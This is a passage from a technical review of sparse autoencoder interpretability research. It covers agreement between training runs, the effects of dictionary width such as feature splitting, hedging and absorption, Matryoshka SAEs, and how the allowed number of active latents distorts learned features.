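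The two headline figures measure nearly the same quantity, because the mean reappearance probability is the share of latents you would expect to match in one other run. Differences in model and width can't fully explain the gap between the figures. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on a version of Pythia-160M, and at layer 7 about 57% of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs. The average match rate was therefore at least 54%, well above 42%. The matching method also explains little of the gap, since they matched each latent to its nearest neighbour but got almost the same matches with one-to-one pairing.

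The most likely reason the two results differ is that Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder rows to match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports an experiment on images of handwritten digits in which 48% of latents had a match by decoder direction, but fewer than 2% did when the encoder also had to match. The source of the activations may also contribute, because Paulo and Belrose used the MLP output and Gerasimov and colleagues used the residual stream.

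The encoder helps decide when a latent fires, so the 75% measures agreement about directions, while the 42% is closer to a measure of agreement about both directions and firing. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly notes that the values of the latents can change between runs even where the dictionary is fairly stable.

### Many sets of axes for one plane

Suppose part of a network's activity lies in a plane, as it might for a concept that occupies several dimensions. Latents can't take negative values, so a dictionary needs at least three directions to reach every point of the plane. Suppose one run learns directions a₁, a₂ and a₃ at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another learns b₁, b₂ and b₃ at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each direction is 60° from its nearest neighbours in the other dictionary, which gives a cosine of 0.5, so the two dictionaries have no latents in common under the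 usual threshold.

They nevertheless describe the plane equally well. The activation 2a₁ + a₂ is the same point as 2b₁ + b₃. Both descriptions use two latents, with strengths 2 and 1, so they have the same reconstruction error and sparsity. You can also translate exactly between the two, since a₁ = b₁ + b₃ and b₁ = a₁ + a₂.

Whether the choice is arbitrary depends on how the activations lie in the plane. If they are spread evenly around the centre, the training loss favours neither dictionary. If they cluster at 0°, 120° and 240°, the first dictionary is the better description because it needs one latent where the second needs two. In the synthetic experiment, the plane contained 20 true directions, but the runs failed to agree on them. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered those directions afterwards by taking activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired, adding the reconstruction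 error back to that latent's direction, and clustering the results. The activations therefore contained information about the true directions that the SAEs had not extracted.

By the five tests, two seeds do not give two perspectives. Their dictionaries describe the same object and may do equally well by a shared standard, but neither seed is suited to answering questions that the other isn't. When the dictionaries differ only in their axes for a common plane, they differ as Copernicus's model and Tycho's do: the description changes and nothing is hidden. An orphan like the one for Supreme Court citations may be different, because the other run may lack a latent for that property. That omission would be due to chance, whereas a painter who knows the standpoint can predict what the barn will hide.

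*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends presenting a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition among several. That works for the plane as a whole, but the second dictionary doesn't show that the network has a feature at 60°, since that angle was picked out only because of the seed.

### Whether a unique dictionary is possible

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, and argue in *Position* that researchers should make agreement between runs a main goal of SAE design. They draw on a theorem about sparse dictionaries. Suppose no two different combinations of up to k latents produce the same activation, and two dictionaries both perfectly rebuild a sufficiently varied set of activations using k latents per activation. The dictionaries must then be identical, apart from the order and scale of their entries.

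The first condition fails in a crowded plane, where many combinations reach the same point. The second is also hard to meet, because even for a toy dictionary of 16 latents with k = 3, the theorem relies on a set of 940,800 activations, and that number grows extremely fast with width. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly either. The theorem explains why sparsity can make a dictionary unique, but it doesn't show that a given SAE's dictionary is unique.

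Their experiments give better grounds for optimism. TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M had an average cosine of 0.80 between matched latents, with averages from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. This is a favourable estimate because Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. They also found TopK more consistent than ReLU. Both other studies found the opposite, and nobody has settled why.

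In a synthetic experiment by Song and colleagues with 160 latents for 80 true features, the average cosine between the true features and their best-matching latents was 0.95, but between two runs it was only 0.77. They attribute the disagreement between runs to spare capacity, because several latents can represent one feature equally well and different runs learn different ones. A low match rate between seeds therefore doesn't prove that either dictionary missed the features.

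### Readable labels from untrained networks

Many orphans have clear labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether readability is a sign that latents are real by training SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For each SAE, a language model wrote labels for 100 latents based on passages on which they fired. It was then given new passages with some words marked, and used the label to judge whether the marked words were the ones on which the latent fired.

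For the larger models, labels from the random networks scored about as well as labels from the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each occurrence of a word in a trained model's input with new random noise. Scores fell nearly to chance, which shows that the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

Text gives even a random network's activations some structure. Each word enters as a consistent vector, and random layers largely preserve the differences between these vectors, so an SAE can find a latent for a particular word. Latents from the random networks mostly fired on one or a few distinct tokens. In the trained networks, latents from later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they captured something more abstract.

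The labels from random networks correctly describe when the latents fire, but using them as evidence that training produced those features would be the bootstrapping mistake that Massimi describes. So a higher readability score is not enough to make one dictionary better than another. A researcher also needs at least the score for a randomised network, and preferably a test of what the latents do in the model.

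Gerasimov and colleagues found that stability across seeds distinguished SAEs for a trained GPT-2 from SAEs for a randomly initialised one. The share of stable latents was far lower for the random model, although many of its latents still had high-scoring labels. It is therefore useful to check whether latents recur across seeds, even when their labels are readable.

### Training for agreement, and its price

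Several groups have tried to make SAEs less dependent on the seed. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) require each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with a small allowance for deviation. In practice, they average 32,000 cluster centres that summarise the activations. On the vision model DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched directions in different runs was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for TopK, with almost no loss in reconstruction.

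Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced this agreement to the starting point. Every archetypal run began from the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training. When they gave an ordinary TopK dictionary the same start, it became more stable than the archetypal one. Their results for Pythia-160M use the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine), so lower values mean closer agreement. R² measures reconstruction, and a value of 1 is perfect.

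| Dictionary | Distance between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.112 | 0.914 |

When both started randomly, archetypal dictionaries converged more slowly than ordinary ones. Brzozowski and Chung tested only one group of training settings, so the restriction might help with other settings. Fel and colleagues also report that their dictionaries were much better at separating the objects in synthetic collages, a benefit unrelated to stability. But agreement that comes from a shared start is not evidence that the data determine the dictionary, since always using the same seed would have the same effect.

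Jedryszek and Crook instead added a penalty on large weights. In TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that passed the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the latents died, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the dictionary they examined most closely, so the number of shared latents rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not test this by training a small one without the penalty. The surviving latents were more useful for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activity to change what it writes. Among latents with a usable label, steering succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 6% without the penalty.

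Of the methods so far, the one in *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) has the smallest reported drawbacks. In an ordinary SAE, a latent's encoder row and decoder direction can end up nearly unrelated. Aligned training forces their dot product to equal 1 for every latent. On Gemma 2 2B, this made runs with different seeds more similar, improved reconstruction and nearly eliminated dead latents. However, ordinary training did slightly better on Gemma at removing an unwanted association from a classifier, such as one between gender and profession, when few latents fired. Brzozowski and Chung also combined aligned training with p-annealing, which gradually turns the L1 penalty into something closer to a count of active latents. On Pythia-160M, p-annealing alone preserved the model's predictions slightly better than the combination at the highest sparsity levels. They have tried aligned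 training on only two models.

One can also combine dictionaries from different runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable latents, but producing it required training several SAEs. During the final training, some latents drifted back towards directions that seldom recur, which suggests that those directions help reconstruct the activations even though they differ from run to run.

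## Dictionary width in GPT-2

In practice, widening a dictionary changes the existing latents as well as adding new ones, so width affects more than how complete the list is. Some of the old latents break into narrower ones, some merge, and some stop firing on cases they used to cover.

### One latent becomes three

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several widths on the MLP of a one-layer language model. A single latent fired on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols, in the dictionary with 512 latents, while three did in the dictionary with 4,096. Of those three, one fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 that decodes to readable text, a distinction they had not been looking for.

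The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit can't follow a token made of digits. Accordingly, the digit latent gave digits much less support as the next token than the letter latent did. The split therefore showed a detail of the model's predictions that wasn't visible in the single latent.

Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, and that a narrower dictionary gives a summary of that set. If so, the exact width matters little. A split also doesn't show that the network lacks the general concept, because dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies, as *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out.

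### Turning one dictionary into another

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any width returns an ideal set. They trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small at layer 8, each twice as wide as the one before and all with the same sparsity penalty and 300 million tokens of training text. In the table, "loss recovered" measures how well GPT-2 predicts text from the rebuilt activations. A value of 1 means it predicts as well as from the real activations, and 0 means no better than with the activations set to zero.

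| Width | L0 | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 0.942 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.955 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.965 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 0.975 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.978 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 |

L0 hardly changes from 3,072 latents upwards, so sparsity can't explain the differences there.

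Because an SAE's output is a sum over its latents, you can add latents from another SAE for the same activations, or take some out, and measure the error again. Leask and colleagues call this stitching, and they used it to turn each dictionary into the next wider one:

1. For each latent in the wider dictionary, they find its highest cosine similarity to any latent in the narrower one.
2. If that value is below 0.7, they call the latent novel. Otherwise they call it a reconstruction latent.
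3. They add the novel latents to the narrower dictionary one by one.
4. They link latents across the two dictionaries wherever the cosine is above 0.7. For each linked group, they then remove the narrow dictionary's members and insert the wide dictionary's members.

Researchers chose the threshold of 0.7 after inserting each latent from the 1,536-latent dictionary, one at a time, into the 768-latent dictionary. Latents below the threshold tended to lower the error, which suggests that they carried something the narrow dictionary lacked. Latents above it tended to raise the error, because the dictionary then counted the same thing twice. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the threshold was 0.4, so a latent's label depends on a threshold that researchers have to set for each model.

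Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768. Adding these novel latents cut the error by almost 10% and raised L0. The swaps then brought L0 down. Leask and colleagues report that swaps also lowered the error on average in the main experiment, but they write in an appendix that swapping generally raises it. The table gives an error of 2.72 for the narrower dictionary and 2.22 for the wider one. A 10% cut takes 2.72 to about 2.45, so the swaps together must lower the error further, even if many single swaps don't. Reconstruction latents therefore also add some precision.

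One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the narrow dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs where the latent fires, the narrow dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the wide dictionary's is only 0.29 higher, so the narrow dictionary leaves something out.

A new seed can't account for the 43% of latents that Leask and colleagues found to be novel. When they compared dictionaries of equal width, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so you would expect about 6% to look novel by chance. That match rate is higher than in most studies of seeds, but Gerasimov and colleagues also found that dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty were unusually stable.

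### What "Einstein" is made of

Some latents in the wider dictionaries matched several latents in the narrower ones, which simple splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues suspected these latents were compounds. They trained a meta-SAE, an SAE that rebuilds the latent directions of another SAE instead of a network's activations. Theirs rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary from about four of 2,304 meta-latents.

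The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system split into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check many such splits, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It was correct for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

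The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary of about the same width. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest latent direction from that dictionary, the meta-SAE lost little accuracy. Many latents in a wide dictionary are therefore partly sums of latents from a narrow one.

The decomposition is only partial, because the meta-SAE explained just 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The decomposition also doesn't prove that GPT-2 builds "Einstein" out of these parts, since a network that stored related people close together would also produce shared directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no width yields a canonical list, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of units that don't break down further. Their evidence that narrow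 dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than their evidence that wide ones consist of compounds.

### Three things that extra latents can do

Leask and colleagues illustrate compounds with the coloured shapes from the earlier example, which can be described with either six latents or nine. If all six directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the SAE's offset is zero, widening the dictionary can have three different effects.

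| Change to the dictionary | Width | Latents firing | Error | Highest cosine with an old latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three colours to a dictionary that has only the three shapes | 3 → 6 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 0 | 0 |
| Replace "red" with three latents in the same direction, one for each shape that is red | 6 → 8 | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 1 |
| Replace all six latents with the nine combinations | 6 → 9 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0.71 |

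Adding the colours gives the dictionary new information, but dividing "red" among three latents only redescribes what it already contained and does not lower the training loss. Real splits usually add a little information because the new directions differ slightly, as they did for letters and digits in base64.

The nine combinations merge properties that vary independently in the network, but training rewards this because it lowers both L0 and the L1 penalty without changing the error. The sum of "red" and "circle" has length √2, so one latent can rebuild it with a strength of 1.41, while two latents need a strength of 1 each. The dictionary of nine is less suited to new colours and combinations. If the network learns a fourth colour, the dictionary of nine needs three more latents, while the dictionary of six needs one. If blue triangles never occurred in the training text, the dictionary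 of nine may have no latent for them, but the dictionary of six can still rebuild them.

Stitching only just classifies the nine as reconstruction latents, because the cosine between "red circle" and "red" is 1/√2, or 0.707. A latent that combined three independent properties would have a cosine of 1/√3, or 0.58, with each of them, and would count as novel although it added no information. Some novel latents in wide dictionaries may be such compounds, although on average the novel latents lowered the error.

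Comparing directions can also miss differences in when latents fire. When "red" divides into three, each new latent matches the old one perfectly in direction but fires on only a third of the old one's cases. Their firing similarity is then √(1/3), or 0.58, by the formula in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) also prove there that two latents can share a direction and never fire together, even if both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, the two kinds of similarity mostly agreed for cosines above 0.5, so this matters less there.

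### Width as a choice of grain

There is a good case that different widths give different valid views of the activations. All eight dictionaries describe the same activations, and they differ by more than a new seed would explain. Stitching also translates between neighbouring widths, though it works better from wide to narrow. Nothing in the 768-latent dictionary would let you predict a latent for "make sure" in a wider one.

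The case also depends on different questions favouring different widths. For each of eight datasets, Leask and colleagues looked for the single latent that best detected a known property, such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review. Accuracy rose with width on only some of the datasets. They also tested how well silencing latents could remove one concept without disturbing others. Scores on this test tended to fall as width grew, though not at every step. They recommend trying several widths for each task.

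A more recent experiment shows that the network matters too. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) trained four language models on facts about invented authors, then tried to remove the facts about one author at a time. For each author, they found the latents that fired more for that author than for the others, and suppressed them. Their score divides the damage to the model's predictions about the chosen author by the damage to its predictions about the rest, so a score of 1 means equal damage to both.

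| Model | 4K latents | 16K latents | 64K latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.17 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 2.62 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 4.32 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 4.35 | 6.06 |

In GPT-2 Large, a wider dictionary led to fairly selective forgetting instead of indiscriminate damage, but in GPT-2 Small it made the results slightly worse. Hatua and colleagues suggest that a wider dictionary helps when it separates the latents used for the chosen author from those used for the others. With the wider dictionary, overlap among the latents most specific to an author fell from 0.90 to 0.47 in GPT-2 Large but rose from 0.89 to nearly 1 in GPT-2 Small. The pattern was weaker in Llama. Some of the effect may also come from sparsity, because they held the penalty weight fixed instead of L0.

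This result supports choosing width by trial for each network, but it is weaker evidence that two widths can give two valid views of the same network. The task was the same for all four models, so the best width depended on the network rather than on the question being asked.

### Narrow dictionaries mix features together

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that narrow dictionaries often misrepresent the features they include, as well as leaving others out. When a feature has no latent of its own, part of it gets mixed into the latents of features that tend to occur with it.

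Their simplest example has one latent and two perpendicular features of strength 1. Feature B occurs only together with feature A, as "bird" occurs only with "animal". A is present alone on 30% of inputs, both are present on 10%, and neither is present on the rest. The encoder and the decoder share one direction d of length 1. With the offsets at zero, the error on an activation x is ‖x‖² − (x·d)², which gives:

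| Direction of the latent | Error when A is alone | Error when A and B are present | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A + 0.3B, rescaled to length 1 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

Training therefore produces the mixed latent rather than the clean one. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the mixed latent fires no more often than the clean one. In a variant where B occurred mostly without A, the latent included a negative amount of B. When the two features were merely correlated and the SAE had two latents, it recovered both features perfectly, so the narrow width caused the mixing.

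Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in a language model by training SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. They added 64 latents to each SAE and continued training it, alongside a copy without the additions. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent should shift along the new one's direction. They measured this shift against the copy and subtracted the amount that 64 random directions would give. The shift was far larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536. A very low L0 also increased the shift in some SAEs, but much less than a narrow width did.

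A single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 latents came to fire on CSS, the code that styles web pages. Among the original latents, the one whose component in the new latent's direction shrank most fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to CSS files. The "rel" latent had apparently contained a little of "CSS" before the new latent was added.

Whether this is an error depends on how someone uses the latent. In the example with A and B, the average activation on inputs with A is A + 0.25B, which is close to the mixture, so the mixed latent summarizes those inputs well. But using it to steer a model towards A also strengthens B, and nothing in the latent separates the two.

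### Wide dictionaries leave holes

Making the dictionary wider reduces hedging but causes feature absorption. Suppose the SAE has latents for both A and B. When both features are present, it can fire both latents, or it can give B's latent the direction A + B and keep A's latent silent. The second option has the same error but fires one latent instead of two. The red circle example works the same way, except that here A keeps its own latent, which doesn't fire when B is present.

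Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. Anyone using the general latent to find female characters would miss Lily and Sue. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this effect with latents for the first letter of a word and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries.

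A hole like this is hard to defend as a finer view, which would have a latent for "Lily" and still show that Lily is female. The wide dictionary contains that information in the direction of the "Lily" latent, but a reader who looks only at when latents fire won't find it.

Wide dictionaries may also use their latents poorly. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) considered features that form a curve or surface, such as the circle of weekdays. They trained SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to several dozen, with each latent covering a shorter arc. An SAE might therefore use extra latents to keep dividing a common circle instead of learning a rare feature.

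They worked out when this would happen. Suppose the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n latents reduce the loss on a curved feature in proportion to n^−β. A small β means that extra latents go on helping a little for a long time. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that a dictionary of N latents discovers grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

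With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so doubling the width gives only about 62% more features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Some evidence suggests that real SAEs don't spend many latents on one curve. The points in the circle experiment all lay at the same distance from the centre, whereas the strength of a real feature usually varies. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. If many latents in Gemma Scope shared one curve, many would have a nearly identical neighbour, but they found few live latents that did. A larger share of latents had such neighbours in a dictionary for the vision model Inception-v1, but those could be plain duplicates. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether any real dictionary wastes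 latents on this scale. If one does, its extra width only helps to show exactly where on the curve an activation lies.

### Choosing width by description length

Reconstruction error favours wide dictionaries, and so does sparsity, because compounds and holes both reduce the number of latents that fire. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed a criterion that charges for width. Imagine sending a friend the list of active latents for each token, so that the friend can rebuild the activation. With D latents in the dictionary, naming one takes log₂D bits, and sending its strength takes B bits. The whole message needs at most about

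L0 × (B + log₂D) bits

Among dictionaries with the same error, Ayonrinde and colleagues prefer the one with the shortest message. A published GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits per token at B = 7, while sending GPT-2's 768 numbers directly would take 5,376 bits. For a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, they give 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied B by log₂D where their formula adds them. Adding gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405 but by a much smaller margin.

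A test of the criterion on images of handwritten digits compared SAEs with various widths and values of L0 that all reached the same error. In the widest and sparsest dictionaries, the latents looked like whole digits copied from the data. In the narrowest, they looked like dots and fragments. A dictionary in between gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging because most people would call strokes the parts of a digit.

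The criterion also determines when to add a latent for the combination of two properties. Suppose each property occurs on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, two separate latents take 0.94 bits per input to describe, and adding a third for the combination raises this to 0.95. If they occur together on 5% of inputs, adding the third latent lowers the total from 0.94 to 0.86 bits, so it is worth adding.

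The coloured shapes show that the rule doesn't always prevent fusion. If all nine combinations are equally common, the same calculation gives 5.5 bits for the six latents and 4.5 for the nine, so the nine-latent dictionary has the shorter description even though it hides how the network works. This happens because the calculation counts bits for each latent separately and ignores the fact that exactly one colour is present at a time.

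Applying the criterion also requires training a range of SAEs and deciding how much error to tolerate, and that decision affects which width is best. The criterion can't rank the eight GPT-2 dictionaries, for example. By the formula, the narrowest needs about 580 bits per token and the widest about 1,040, but the narrowest has more than twice the error.

### Several widths at once

Ayonrinde and colleagues note that a hierarchy can shorten a description: one sends "bird" only after sending "animal". Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, build a similar order into training. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues gave one SAE 65,536 latents and required the first 2,048 to rebuild each activation by themselves. The first 6,144 had to do so too, then the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all of them. The loss is the sum of the five errors:

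‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

where x̂₁ uses only the first 2,048 latents, and so on. This discourages absorption. If the latent for female words sits in the first group and the latent for "Lily" in a later one, a hole at "Lily" would increase the first error, because the first group has nothing to fill it with.

They compared the result with a BatchTopK dictionary of similar width on Gemma 2 2B, both with an average of 40 active latents.

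| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate in the first-letter test | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance in activations explained | 70% | 72% |

In a separate comparison at 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka directions and 55% in the BatchTopK ones, which suggests that the Matryoshka SAE had fewer compound latents. On most tests, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady as they grew wider, while other types often got worse. Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train.

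For a user who needs both general and specific latents, a nested dictionary removes much of the reason to choose between a narrow dictionary and a wide one. The user still has to set the maximum width and the sizes of the nested groups, and those sizes affect the result. With three groups instead of five, Bussmann and colleagues got more absorption and better predictions from the rebuilt activations. With ten, they got slightly less absorption, but worse predictions and less readable latents. The inner groups also don't fully replace separate narrow dictionaries, because BatchTopK dictionaries of the same widths explained more of the variance.

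The inner groups also hedge, as narrow dictionaries usually do. Chanin and colleagues point out that the first group is in effect a small SAE, so Matryoshka training trades absorption for hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to a general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues gave the inner groups' errors less weight in the loss to make the two effects roughly cancel. Multiplying the weight by about 0.75 for each step inwards improved several scores on Gemma 2 2B. But in a toy example whose specific features differed in frequency, no single weight suited all of them. The general latent's encoder still included some of the most common feature and subtracted a little of the rarest.

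According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting keeps the early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same ones will reappear in a run with a different seed or at another level of sparsity.

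## The number of latents that may fire

Width is the number of latents in a dictionary, and L0 is how many of them may fire to describe a single activation. Most researchers treat L0 as a free choice, balancing the accuracy of the descriptions against their length. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), for instance, compares dictionaries that allow between 16 and 256 latents per input and treats the results as a Pareto front, a curve on which you can reduce the error only by letting more latents fire.

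If this is right, different L0s may well give different valid views of the same activations. A dictionary with a lower L0 would leave out detail but get nothing wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso disagree. In a blog post that accompanies their paper, *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, they trace the idea to two assumptions. The first is that if two dictionaries have the same L0, the one that reconstructs better is the better dictionary. The second is that any reasonably low L0 is as valid as any other. The second assumption would be plausible if lowering L0 only silenced some latents, but lowering it also changes the directions of the latents that still fire.

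### Dictionaries for known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with artificial activations built from features they had chosen. Their smallest model had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 (the average number of features present per input) was 2. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK dictionary with L0 set to 2 recovered all five features.

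They then lowered L0 to 1.8. BatchTopK allows a fractional L0 because it counts active latents across a whole batch. They started this run from the correct dictionary, so any mistake had to come from training. Each of the latents for the four other features took on some of the common feature but none of the other three. If the common feature tended to be absent when the others were present, the four latents took on a negative amount of it. If the common feature was uncorrelated with the others, the latents did not mix features. Below an L0 of about 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

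The negative mixtures are especially worrying in language models because most topics rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry could contain a negative component of the feature for Harry Potter.

A larger model had 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was set to 11, it learned every feature exactly. When L0 was set to 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for common features were the worst. When L0 was set to 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct.

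To compare reconstruction, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE by hand with the 50 correct directions and let it use five latents per input. Its error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained dictionary of mixtures. The trained dictionary also reconstructed better at an L0 of 1, where its latents bore almost no relation to the features. A training method that always found the correct features would therefore look worse than existing methods on a plot of error against L0, at every L0 below the true one. Reconstruction error can't be used to compare widths, as we have already seen, and in these cases it fails even between dictionaries of equal width and equal L0.

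### Why the correct directions lose

Two features are enough to show the mechanism. Let the features A and B be perpendicular directions of length 1, and allow only one latent to fire. Let p be the share of inputs containing A that also contain B. The latent for A starts out pointing along A, and we tilt it towards B by an angle θ. There are no offsets, and the latent always fires at the strength that gives the best reconstruction.

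When A is present alone, the tilted latent leaves an error of sin²θ. When both are present, the activation has a squared length of 2. The latent captures (cos θ + sin θ)² of that, which equals 1 + sin 2θ, and leaves an error of 1 − sin 2θ. The expected error is

p(1 − sin 2θ) + (1 − p) sin²θ

and its slope is −2p cos 2θ + (1 − p) sin 2θ. At θ = 0 the slope is −2p, so a small tilt helps whenever B ever accompanies A. The benefit on the inputs with B grows in proportion to the tilt, while the harm on the inputs without B grows only with its square. For p = 0.5:

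| Tilt towards B | Error when A is alone | Error when A and B are present | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 15° | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 32° | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

The best angle θ satisfies tan 2θ = 2p/(1 − p), which gives about 32° here. Even if B accompanies A on only 10% of inputs, the best angle is about 6°.

The same formula describes the hedging that Chanin and colleagues found in narrow dictionaries, where B had no latent of its own. Here B can have a good latent, but the limit on L0 stops it from firing.

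Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version for any number of perpendicular features. Suppose that all the directions in a TopK dictionary are correct, and that the latent for one feature sometimes fires when a second feature is present but the second feature's latent is not selected. Tilting the first latent slightly towards the second feature then lowers the expected error. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum, and training moves towards slightly different dictionaries with a lower error. The condition holds if any input contains more features than the number of latents that may fire.

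### What an offset changes

The proof assumes that the SAE has no offsets, but real SAEs have them. The decoder's offset can add a fixed amount c of B to every reconstruction. The latent then only has to supply the rest of B, and the slope at θ = 0 becomes −2(p − c).

If B's own latent doesn't fire, training pulls c towards the average amount of B over all inputs. Suppose A is present on half of the inputs, and B is present on 50% of the inputs with A and 10% of the inputs without it. Then c is about 0.3 and the slope is −0.4 instead of −1, so the latent still tilts towards B, but the benefit is smaller. If B is equally common with and without A, c equals p and the slope is zero. If B is rarer when A is present, c is larger than p and the latent tilts away from B.

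This agrees with the five-feature experiment, where uncorrelated features didn't mix and negatively correlated features mixed negatively. Neither result follows from the theorem alone. Without an offset, the tilt appears even if features occur together only occasionally, and it is always towards the other feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that negative correlations reverse the tilt, but the slope they derive can't change sign because the strengths in their proof are all positive.

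The agreement may also depend on BatchTopK, which drops the weakest values across a whole batch, so whether B's latent fires depends mostly on how strong B is. TopK instead keeps only the strongest values in each input. B's latent is then more likely to be dropped when A is present, and an offset may not fully cancel the tilt.

With offsets, a low L0 therefore makes the dictionary worse through correlations between features. This still matters for language models, because almost any two properties of text are at least slightly correlated.

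### Too low and too high

An earlier post, *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, describes a model of 20 features with a true L0 of about 5, in which one feature made all the others more likely. The dictionaries always had 20 latents.

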